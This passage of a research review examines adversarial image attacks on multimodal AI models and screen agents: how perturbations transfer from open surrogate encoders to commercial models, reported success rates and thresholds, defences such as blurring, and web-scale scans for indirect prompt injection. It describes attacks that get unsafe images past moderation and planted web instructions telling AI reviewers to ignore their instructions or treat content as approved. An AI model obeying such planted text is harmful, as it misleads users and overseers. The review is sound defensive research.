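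This is not a large obstacle, however, because anyone with an account and a set of altered images can run the missing test, as the 2026 papers show. Leaving this information out of the paper therefore means some extra work for a determined attacker. It also leaves the provider without a warning about its own product, which may remove its main reason to act.

A defender of the statement can reply that it is meant to set a norm for researchers, not to control readers. That norm has some value, because reviewers can hold a team to its declaration that it stayed offline, and a student who reads enough such statements learns that attacking a live system is not a normal first step. Lent and colleagues likewise treat keeping attacks away from real-world systems as a good example of minimising harm.

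The case for the norm is particularly strong in research on grounding. A researcher testing whether an agent can be made to press the wrong button could easily be tempted to use a real website, where the wrong button might delete a stranger's booking. Staying offline makes the study somewhat less realistic but prevents that outcome entirely. The sentence in the 2024 paper was therefore worth including, even though it offers much less protection than a casual reader might suppose.

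It is harder to say whether the norm has much influence, because none of these papers measures whether ethics statements change what researchers do. Researchers also have an incentive not to follow it, since a team that stays offline gives up the result that would attract the most attention. Wang and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues all promote their methods by citing success against the newest commercial models.

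A rule against all live testing would also be too broad. Lent and colleagues describe a 2023 study that scanned web traffic to learn how the war in Ukraine was affecting critical infrastructure there. The researchers could hardly have done this in a laboratory, and a careless scan might have disrupted systems that civilians needed. They designed the scan not to interrupt traffic, let people opt out, protected any sensitive data they found, and worked with a non-governmental organisation to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publishing. These precautions protected people during the study, and the warning to the authorities, which a laboratory-only statement does not include, also dealt with part of the risk from publication.

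Researchers may also treat the statement as a substitute for thinking about harm. Lent and colleagues object to ethics sections written after the work is finished, and want researchers to consider harm while planning the study and seeking funding. They say researchers should also weigh the harm of not doing a study. A team that asks these questions early can still change the experiment or decide whom to contact, but one that first asks them on the day of submission can do little more than report that the experiment took place in a laboratory.

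### When a laboratory test tells too little

Albert and colleagues worry more that people will trust a result that was never properly tested outside the laboratory than that a test will have effects outside it.

The attacks reviewed are unusual because the person using them may be the one who needs protection. A protester might wear a patterned shirt to avoid identification by a camera, and could face arrest if the shirt fails. This was a practical concern for the team, as several members report that advocates had approached them about using such techniques in high-risk situations.

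The evidence behind the attacks was thin. Researchers typically tested a pattern on a large set of digital images, then added a small physical demonstration. Six of the seven papers used one to ten people, and the seventh did not give a number. Few reported details such as age, gender or race, so readers could not tell whether the attack depended on who wore the pattern. Two of the teams noted that physical results differed from digital ones.

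In one of the seven studies, researchers designed patches to hide people from a detector and tested them mainly by digitally adding them to existing photographs. They also tried printed patches, but Albert and colleagues could not determine who took part or how the researchers controlled the test. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the patches worked "quite well" and that real security systems might be vulnerable.

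Albert and colleagues recommend more physical testing, with more varied participants and settings, proper documentation, and a clear account of the limits in the introduction and conclusion as well as the methods. They accept that better testing can produce better attacks, which could help people evade the police as well as persecution. They also worry that researchers with no experience of working with vulnerable groups could harm those groups while trying to include them, and they hope that ethics boards would catch this.

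Their advice does not fully apply to grounding attacks, because the attacker and the victim are usually different people and nobody relies on a misdirected click for their own safety. The point about evidence still applies. A laboratory result can exaggerate the danger, for instance because the researchers knew the model's parameters and delivered every altered pixel intact. It can also understate the danger. Nie and colleagues argue that an attack developed on a few models may work poorly on newer or differently built ones, so testers who rely on such attacks could substantially underestimate the real risk.

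Researchers who stay in the laboratory should therefore limit their claims as carefully as their experiments. Gao and colleagues only partly do this. They disown real-world use in their ethics statement, but their conclusion refers to the grounding abilities of MLLMs in general, although they tested a single model. A product manager who reads only the abstract and conclusion could become too alarmed about one product and have no idea whether to worry about another.

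Researchers can add much of the missing realism without involving live users. For a robot, someone eventually has to print the image and place it in front of a camera. A screen agent's input is digital even in normal use, so a researcher can reproduce many working conditions offline. The researcher can compress and shrink screenshots as a real application would, restrict the altered pixels to the space of an advertisement, and test the attack on user instructions that weren't used to create it. These steps put no one at risk and would make an offline result considerably more informative. Offline tests cannot reproduce the processing and safeguards that a commercial provider keeps private, so finding out whether an attack survives them requires querying the service itself.

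## Testing whether a laboratory attack works on deployed models

In 2026, several teams fooled commercial models with images computed on openly available surrogate models. They succeeded often enough to show that keeping an image-reading model's parameters secret does little to stop an attacker from making it misdescribe a whole picture. There is much less evidence on whether an attacker can misdirect a model's clicks the same way.

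### Why an attack can transfer

Two vision encoders trained separately produce different numbers for the same photograph, but they tend to arrange photographs in similar ways. For example, both will place two pictures of sheep close together and far from a picture of a motorboat.

A transfer attack relies on this shared arrangement. The attacker picks a target image $X_{\text{target}}$, say of sheep, and looks for a small change $\delta$ to a picture of a motorboat, $X$, that moves it towards the sheep in several surrogate encoders at once:

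$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \cos\big(E_j(X+\delta),\, E_j(X_{\text{target}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $E_j$ is one of $J$ surrogate encoders, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The formula doesn't include the victim model, but if that model's encoder arranges pictures roughly as the surrogates do, the altered motorboat picture will probably move towards the sheep in its embedding space too.

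Nie and colleagues checked this on models they could inspect by comparing how two versions of CLIP and two open MLLMs arranged 1,000 captioned photographs. They found strong similarities in the later stages of processing. Only the developer can make this comparison for a commercial model, so the main evidence that its encoder resembles the surrogates is that the attacks work. Nie and colleagues also argue mathematically that an attack that suits all the surrogates should transfer better. They assume that the victim model behaves roughly like a mixture of the surrogates, and they acknowledge that the argument guarantees nothing about an unseen model.

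The resemblance is only partial. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran one image through ten encoders and found that the encoders weighted quite different regions. An attack that concentrates on the regions most important to a surrogate may barely alter the regions most important to the victim model. Using several surrogates reduces this problem. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP encoders with one, their attack's average success rate on three commercial models fell from about 60% to 14%. The stronger attack by Nie and colleagues depends less on a variety of surrogates and still averaged 60% success on six models with only one.

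Tuning an attack further on the surrogate can make it transfer less well. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a common three-stage attack on older models that match pictures with captions. Removing the third stage slightly weakened the attack on the surrogate but raised its success rate on a different model from 32.4% to 35.7%, because that stage had fitted the attack to peculiarities of the surrogate. A very high success rate with full access to one model is therefore poor evidence that an attack will work on others.

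### Success rates on commercial models

Three of the 2026 studies use nearly the same design. The researchers take 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition, pair each with an unrelated target photograph, and alter the original so that a model will describe the target instead. They compute every alteration on surrogates and send the result to the commercial model only for the final test. The commercial model describes both the altered image and the target, and a second language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as successful if the rating is above 0.5. All three studies use a perturbation budget of 16/255 for their main results.

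| Victim model | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 92.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 60.8% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 76.8% (Opus), 72.9% (Sonnet) | 69.2% | 81.6% (Sonnet) |
| Claude 4.7 | – | 76.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 67.4% (Flash) | 81.3% | – |
| Gemini 3 | 50.8% (Flash) | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 | – | 70.2% | 80.9% (Flash-Lite) |

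Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten models that they call frontier commercial models, with rates from 62% to 86%. That label is somewhat loose, since at least four of the ten, including Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5, have downloadable parameters, and the Gemini model is a small, cheap version. But the attack also succeeded more than 75% of the time on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each altered image took about four minutes to compute on one consumer graphics card.

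The columns of the table are less comparable than they look. All three teams also tested an earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, which succeeded 38%, 37% and 47% of the time on GPT-5.4 in their respective tests, and roughly 63%, 65% and 76% of the time on Claude 4.6. Part of the gap may come from settings, since Yuan and colleagues switched off a feature that uses extra target images. So a ten-point difference between two papers may reflect how the teams ran the test. A comparison within a single paper is better evidence. Under the same conditions, Nie and colleagues raised success on GPT-5.4 from 46.5% with the best earlier attack to 77.2% with their own.

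Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report still higher figures for GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They reached up to 93% without querying the victim model while building the attack, and up to 97% when they did query it. These are their best results, so they aren't comparable with the averages above.

Describing a picture is a fairly artificial task, so Nie and colleagues also tested two others. They asked six commercial models the kind of questions a user might ask about a photograph, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the original photographs to 16.1% on the altered versions. They also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained a given kind of unsafe content, such as violence. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe images before they were altered and 9.1% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 65.7% to 1.0%. This test comes closest to a harm that somebody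 might want to cause, because a person uploading forbidden images only needs to get them past a filter. However, it used general-purpose models with a moderation prompt, and a real platform may combine such a model with other checks, including human reviewers.

Letting the model reason for longer does little to prevent the attack. When Yuan and colleagues turned on extended reasoning in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rates stayed within three percentage points of the originals. They suggest that the attack corrupts the image before the reasoning starts, so the model reasons about the wrong picture. Nie and colleagues found that success on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. They present this as a sign that reasoning can amplify the error, but the whole-number percentages suggest a sample of about 100 images, too few for a six-point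 difference to establish that.

### How similar is similar enough

The similarity rating compares two pieces of text. It does not measure how much the altered image looks like the target, or whether every detail of the model's answer is correct. The rating model is instructed to ignore wording and minor details. A rating between 0.5 and 0.7 means the texts describe the same subject from a different perspective or with details missing, 0.8 to 0.9 means they describe the same subject in closely related ways, and 1.0 means they are nearly identical.

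Nie and colleagues give an example of a partial success. They altered a photograph of a motorboat to make models describe sheep in a grassy field. Claude mentioned both sheep and a boat, describing three sheep peering out of the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat loaded on top. An answer like this would probably pass a threshold of 0.5 and fail one of 0.9.

The choice of threshold changes the results enormously. Yuan and colleagues counted successes in the same set of answers at four thresholds:

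| Victim model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |

The success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 could accurately be reported as 94% or 12%, depending on the threshold used. The rate Wang and colleagues report on Claude 4.7 similarly falls from 76.5% to 49.6% at a threshold of 0.7 and to 9.5% at 0.9.

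Even a perfect attack might not reach 0.9 every time, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph often mention different things. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 0.9 column as the true rate and the others as exaggeration. Researchers could estimate the highest rate any attack could achieve by having the model describe the unaltered target twice and checking how often the two descriptions pass. None of the three teams reports this control, so readers can't tell how far 12% is from that maximum.

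Yuan and colleagues also ran four older attacks, which serve as an accidental control. On commercial models, these attacks had success rates of 0% or 1% at the 0.5 threshold, so unrelated descriptions rarely pass by chance. But on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, the same attacks had success rates between 9% and 16% at 0.5, and between 54% and 68% at 0.3. Something about that model's answers, or the way the rating model handled them, produces passes without a working attack. At the 0.9 threshold, the new attack's success rate on Gemma 3 was 9.5%, slightly below the 10% for one of the older attacks.

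Yuan and colleagues counted keywords as a check that doesn't need a model to rate the answers. For each of 100 pairs, they took up to three nouns that identify the main subjects of the target image and looked for them in the attacked model's answer. At least one noun appeared in 73% of answers from GPT-5.4 and 92% from Claude Opus 4.6. All of the nouns appeared in 20% and 28%, respectively. The attack very often introduces something from the target image, but much less often replaces the whole scene.

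Which of these numbers matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone evading a content filter only needs the model to stop reporting the violence, even if it describes the sheep badly. Even the 0.5 threshold may understate that danger, because an answer that matches neither picture counts as a failed attack. The stricter thresholds are a better guide when the attacker needs the model to see a particular product, name or button, because the details then have to be right.

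### Smaller changes, compression and blur

Transfer attacks need larger changes to the image than attacks with full access. Nie and colleagues achieved average success rates of 47.7%, 67.3% and 81.4% on six commercial models at budgets of 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. At the smallest budget, success fell from about 80% to 25% on Kimi K2.5, but GPT-5.4 was still fooled half the time. The results for the two smaller budgets again appear to come from about 100 images, so a measured 50% could easily reflect a true rate of 40% or 60%.

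Yuan and colleagues tested smaller changes and found that success averaged 28.3% at 8/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. With full access to the model, Ran and Zhao could still steer at least a quarter of clicks at 4/255. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that an attacker without the parameters is much less able to succeed with very slight changes.

Changes within a budget of 16/255 are sometimes visible. In tests by Nie and colleagues, one model described an altered image as "distorted, glitched", and others described theirs as surreal or composite. A person looking closely might notice the same thing, but an automated system may have nobody checking the images.

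Ordinary image processing has a mixed effect. On 100 pairs, Yuan and colleagues recorded these success rates at the 0.5 threshold:

| Processing before the model sees the image | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 43% | 55% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80% | 48% | 55% |
| Cropping to 90% and enlarging again | 83% | 59% | 63% |
| Slight blur | 29% | 3% | 22% |

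Compression and cropping gave no useful protection against this attack, but a slight blur removed most of its effect. By contrast, compression and blur each reduced the attack on clicks to almost nothing. Compression probably failed here because methods built for transfer favour coarse patterns, and JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail. On four open models, Wang and colleagues found that compression had a somewhat larger effect, cutting the attack's average success rate from 88.6% to 70.1%. Purification, in which an image-generating model cleans up the picture before the victim model receives it, cut the average to 42.7%.

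Blurring every upload to stop the attack could also make the model less useful. Yuan and colleagues did not report how the blur affected descriptions of normal photographs, and a screen agent has to read small text, which blurring could make illegible.

### Newer models and older attacks

The first table shows no consistent improvement in defences from older to newer models. Wang and colleagues succeeded in 92.5% of attempts on GPT-4o and 60.8% on the later GPT-5.4, and their success rate also fell by 11 percentage points between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1. But it rose by seven points from Claude 4.6 to Claude 4.7.

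None of these comparisons can show what caused the difference. Between two versions, a developer may change the model's size, the encoder, the training data, the way the service resizes images and the checks around the model, and usually doesn't publish the details. The style of the answers could also matter, because longer and more specific descriptions can differ in more ways. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one component at a time, which they can do with an open model but not with a commercial one.

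A lower success rate on a new model may also reflect the attack more than the model. GPT-5.4 looked fairly resistant when Yuan and colleagues tested it, with a success rate of 44.5%, but the method of Nie and colleagues reached 77.2%. Both attacks used the same three CLIP encoders as surrogates, so the whole gain came from better use of old public models and from any differences in how the two teams ran their tests.

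The most recent models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the teams tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in December 2026. The attacks have worked on every commercial model these teams tried, so it would be surprising if the next generation were immune, but the results don't support a numerical estimate of how vulnerable it would be. Nie and colleagues warn against treating a result for one version as a measurement of others in the same family, and note that a provider can update a service without changing its name.

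### From wrong descriptions to wrong locations

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how models identify what is in a picture. Misdirecting a screen agent is harder, because the attacker must make the model match one phrase to the wrong place on the screen while keeping most of the screen recognisable. Making the whole screenshot resemble another picture won't do that. The location the model gives also depends on details such as how the service resizes a screenshot and how the model writes coordinates. These probably vary more between models than how they identify the topic of a photograph.

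Ren and colleagues provide one of the few measurements of how well attacks on grounding transfer between models. They computed attacks on CLIP and applied them to ALBEF, an older image-and-text model that isn't an MLLM, using the RefCOCO+ photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the overlap (IoU) between the model's boxes for the original and altered inputs was below 0.5. With a perturbation budget of only 2/255, their attack succeeded in 51% to 62% of cases, depending on the surrogate and the set of photographs.

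This result is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the attack also replaces a word in the user's phrase. The new word may refer to a different object, in which case the box should move. An attacker who plants an image on a web page can't edit what the user typed. Ren and colleagues separate the effects of the image and word changes for matching pictures with captions, but not for grounding. In the caption test, with CLIP as the surrogate and ALBEF as the victim, standard attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time by changing only pixels and 9.2% by changing only a word. The complete new attack reached 22.0%. On grounding, three older attacks usually scored within three points of the new one, although the new one clearly beat them on captions. That pattern would make sense if the changed word caused most of the effect on grounding in all four attacks.

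The successful attacks on commercial models may also be poorly suited to screenshots. Yuan and colleagues state that they did not design their method for screenshots full of text, and Wang and colleagues report failures when the target image contains dense text and the original has strong contrasting textures. Both teams also used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, while a full-HD screenshot has about 41 times as many pixels.

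In tests on screens, Ran and Zhao's steering attack seldom worked on a second model, even a closely related one. Yang and colleagues misled a commercial model, but they used visible decoy icons. None of these studies shows a hidden perturbation steering where a commercial model clicks or draws a box.

### What a laboratory result supports

How well a laboratory result predicts an attack's success on a deployed product depends first on what the product contains. If the product runs an unchanged copy of the tested model, the remaining uncertainty is whether compression, resizing or other components around the model change the result.

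An attack's success on the surrogate, the model used to compute it, is very weak evidence that it will work on a closed model. Researchers can get much better evidence, without querying any commercial service, by testing the attack on other open models. Nie and colleagues ran seven such models on their own machines, and their attack succeeded on them 87% of the time on average. It averaged 81% on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok, the four best-known closed models in the study. For M-Attack, an older and weaker method, the averages were 55% on the open models and 37% on the closed ones. The open models were easier to fool, but their results gave a reasonable idea of what to expect from the closed ones. A researcher who stays offline can use such results to say that an attack probably works on commercial services, but should add that its success rate there is likely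 to be lower.

The 2024 experiment by Gao and colleagues does not support even that much, because it did not test the attacks on a second model. Their attack through the encoder is the most likely to transfer, since it depends on the component that models are most likely to share. The attacks that make the model select a box the attacker chose are the most worrying but, judging from the later work on clicks, the least likely to transfer.

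The most informative test still missing would be to compute a steering attack on several unrelated open grounding models, then ask a commercial model to locate an element in the altered screenshots. The researcher needs only the coordinates, so no agent has to be connected to carry out the click, and a wrong answer can't buy or delete anything. Each screenshot should appear in three versions: unaltered, with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes, and with the attack. The result is the difference between versions in how often the model's answer falls inside the attacker's chosen element, which requires no similarity rating or debatable threshold.

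Testing 200 screenshots would take 600 requests, far fewer than the studies of descriptions appear to have made. If the attack steered even a tenth of the answers and the noise steered none, the provider would have a specific problem to fix. If the attack steered none of the 200 answers, its true success rate under those conditions would probably be below 1.5%. That would be reassuring for a single user, but less so for a provider with millions of users. The result would also apply only to the attack and model version tested.

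## Whether attackers use published attacks

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone using a computed perturbation against a deployed MLLM. Criminals do alter images to fool automated systems, but in documented cases they mostly use ordinary editing, such as blurring a logo. Written instructions aimed at AI systems, by contrast, are now easy to find on the public web. The lack of cases involving images is only partly reassuring, because the largest searches for attacks on AI systems covered only text.

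### Blurred logos and missing names

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that attackers ignore this kind of research. Most perturbation attacks use gradients to calculate which small changes to an input will do the most damage. The paper, written by a team that included researchers at Meta and the security company Norton, argues that real attackers reach their goals by easier methods.

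Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports that held over 1,600 entries in August 2022. Searching it for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a conference talk in February 2023, they said they had found no real incident in the database that stemmed from adversarial examples.

They then obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to examine a screenshot of each page, for instance by comparing its logo with those of known brands. In July 2022, it gave uncertain results for 9,174 screenshots of pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages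 they discarded had produced uncertain results for other reasons, such as a brand's new logo.

The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, and some used more than one:

| Most common tricks | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Restyled company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

These were real attacks on a working image-reading system, and they had some success. They required no knowledge of the model and no computation, and phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

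A second case, spam on Facebook, helps explain why attackers might not bother with anything more sophisticated. A spammer who wants to post a forbidden picture has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before the model that examines the picture becomes the main obstacle. A perturbation that fools that model may achieve nothing if another check blocks the spammer, who usually can't tell which one did.

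The third case is a 2021 contest in which entrants altered the code of ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fooled every detector with every page. The winners, two scientists at the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack the copy, but switched to changes based on their knowledge of web pages when they saw how few queries the leading team had used. They won with 320 queries. The fourth-placed team used 9,982, probably with an automated method.

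The contest supports the argument less strongly than the phishing data does, because its rules rewarded teams for using few queries. The winners submitted their last entry after 42 days, and the fourth-placed team's automated method probably took much less human effort. A criminal who can send unlimited queries might well prefer the automated method.

### What the phishing data could not show

Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain how the attackers made those 100 pages. An algorithm could produce a blurred logo that might look the same as one made by guesswork. In their 2023 talk, they again considered whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

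The method could also have missed the kind of attack that Gao and colleagues studied. The researchers picked out suspicious screenshots by eye, so they could have discarded a page with a perturbation too slight to notice. They also looked only at pages that had left the detector unsure, which would have excluded any attack that convinced the detector a phishing page was harmless.

The sample was also small. Even if the researchers could recognise every computed perturbation, finding none in 100 pages would be consistent with up to about 3% of similar pages containing one.

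In 2022, a phisher had to subscribe to the company's product to learn anything about how its detector worked. Today, an attacker targeting a product built on an open-weight MLLM can download the model.

Later research on phishing supports the general picture. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025) draws on 451,000 real phishing sites and identifies three main ways attackers evade detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands. They attack the detector's processing steps directly, imitate harmless logos, or use simple methods such as removing the logo. The first category shows that some attackers target the detection system itself, though not necessarily with a computed perturbation.

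Researchers still cite the 2022 argument as current. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it adds no evidence from the four years in between.

Attackers can find adversarial inputs without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most effective one and repeats the process. Yang and colleagues found their decoy icons by similar trial and error. Criminals may therefore be searching for inputs that fool a model even if evidence shows that they don't compute gradients.

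### Hidden instructions on web pages

Indirect prompt injection is the closest comparison for which there is large-scale evidence. Researchers have published many such attacks, and the targets include web-browsing agents, whose clicks a perturbation could also misdirect. The comparison is inexact because attempting a prompt injection only requires typing a sentence, while making a perturbation takes some programming. If criminals have been slow to adopt prompt injection, they have probably been slower to adopt perturbations.

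In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. It first looked for typical phrases, such as those telling an AI system to ignore its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. These later steps were needed because most of the initial matches were harmless, many of them in articles and research papers about prompt injection.

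Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to adopt a silly tone, recommend a business, or stay away from the site. One page was set up to lure AI systems to another page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and several sites had commands meant to delete all the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and attributed most of them to pranks or experiments.

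Google found little use of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. However, its latest scan covered February 2026, when some of those techniques were only a few months old. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number of cases would roughly triple in a year, but Google gave no absolute counts, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands.

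For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from the October 2025 edition of the same archive, for 3,963 known phrases and variants. They checked the matches and confirmed 15,387 hidden or visible instructions on 11,722 pages. In the archive itself, about eight pages per million were affected.

Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common told an AI system to return random numbers. The table shows the purposes that the researchers assigned, with some instructions counted under more than one:

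| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly with nonsense output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing information | 13 |

The 13 attempts at theft, less than 0.1% of the total, are the most relevant to criminal use. Most of the rest reflect a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software collects their content. About 80% of the instructions came from the sites' operators.

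To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, presenting each page in four formats. The models complied in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. Small models were the most vulnerable, following the hidden instruction 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The overall rate was low partly because models failed to process very long pages. The test also involved only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with access to a payment account would follow such instructions.

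The two scans are not fully independent because both relied on Common Crawl, which largely misses social media and pages behind a login. Both also started from phrases researchers already knew, so they could measure how far known attacks had spread but might have missed instructions worded in a new way.

Security companies have reported more serious attempts. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The scammers hid text on the page to tell any AI system reviewing it that a compliance team had already approved the content. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported real-world attempt to get past an AI advertising reviewer in this way, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attempt succeeding.

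Forcepoint, another security company, found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did see the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. But people can copy a sentence from one another without working together, and Khodayari and colleagues, who also found heavy reuse, say their data does not show coordination.

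Attackers have also used the technique in email, which a scan of public web pages cannot cover. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant.

### The missing search for altered images

Neither large scan could have detected an attack like the one by Gao and colleagues, because both teams searched page text and code, not image pixels.

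The public examples of image attacks on current AI systems appear to be demonstrations by researchers. In July 2026, for example, *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reported that researchers had used an image file to show how AI coding assistants could be made to expose sensitive data. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but it is not evidence that criminals use it. The incident-database search by Apruzzese and colleagues is little help here because it predates the widespread use of MLLMs.

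How much the lack of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely it is that an attack would come to light. Let $\pi$ be the probability someone would have assigned, before looking for reports, to criminals already using such attacks. Let $d$ be the probability that their use would have become public. If there are no reports, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{use} \mid \text{no reports}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

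Someone who starts at 20% and thinks attacks would almost certainly become public ($d$ = 90%) should lower their estimate to about 2%. If $d$ is 10%, the estimate falls only to 18%.

For perturbations, $d$ is probably low. Screen agents often click the wrong button even when nobody has tampered with the image, so a user who saw this happen would have little reason to suspect the image. A platform that let through a violent picture would also tend to blame an ordinary classifier error. Even an investigator who saved the image might not notice anything wrong with it.

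Companies that run these models could check for published attacks more directly. Slight blurring removed most of the effect of one recent attack on commercial models, so a company could run a sample of uploaded images through its model twice, once with blurring, and inspect those for which the answer changed completely. This would miss attacks designed to survive blurring and flag some harmless images with small text, but it would be roughly equivalent to the phrase searches by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues. The company could publish the result without revealing any user's images.

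### The case that most organisations face little risk

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations do not currently need models that resist adversarial inputs. Such models cost more to train and are usually less accurate on normal inputs. If attacks are rare, the extra errors can do more harm than the attacks would.

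They express the trade-off as an equation. Leaving aside the training cost, an ordinary model and a more resistant one are equally good when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = \big(c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big)(1-A+z)$$

$A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ is the accuracy lost by making it resistant, and $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks. $c_n$ is the harm from an ordinary error, and $c_a$ is the harm from an error caused by an attack. The formula's assumptions are that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds (left side) and that the resistant model errs no more often on attacked inputs than on others (right side).

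If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to $z = Ap$. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the resistant model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

The costs can be very different for a screen agent, however. Rearranging the equation gives the point at which resistance starts to pay:

$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} = \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,(A-z)}$$

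Suppose an agent clicks correctly 84% of the time, making it resistant to attack would lower that to 83%, and one click in 100,000 is under attack. The resistant model is then worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 1,200 times as much harm as an ordinary wrong click. That much harm is implausible if most attacks only waste a few seconds, but quite possible if they trigger payments. The result depends heavily on the share of clicks under attack, which nobody has measured for images.

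Raff and colleagues set $p$ by judgment, and put it near zero for attackers with full access to the model because, they reason, such attackers usually have an easier option. For example, an intruder who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the written record.

They also examined eight well-known cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Several were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the affected company. In the one clear case of theft for money, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition and defraud a Chinese government tax office of $77 million. The criminals did not need a perturbation, but deepfakes are a product of machine learning research, so criminals will evidently use such research when it helps them.

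Part of the argument applies less well to MLLMs. When a product uses an open-weight model, attackers can have full access to the model without breaking in. Raff and colleagues also cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, but recent attacks have fooled commercial image-reading models far more often.

They say resistance to attacks should still be a priority for governments, banks and other targets that offer attackers a large reward, and for companies whose models other businesses build into their products. The last group includes most developers of MLLMs. A shop that uses such a model may reasonably decide it faces little risk, but the developer has to consider the risk to every shop, bank and government office that uses it.

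Raff and colleagues also expect the risk to grow. They argue that if a company improves only its conventional security, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore recommend that companies include resistance to such attacks in their long-term plans, even if they don't need it yet.

### Why low use so far is weak evidence about the future

Attackers weigh the effort an attack takes against its reward, so the evidence on past use reflects how difficult and rewarding attacks were at the time. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and AI systems often failed to carry out a malicious action even when the injection worked. Google expects prompt injection attempts to become more common and more sophisticated in the near future, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers have started using agents of their own to automate their work.

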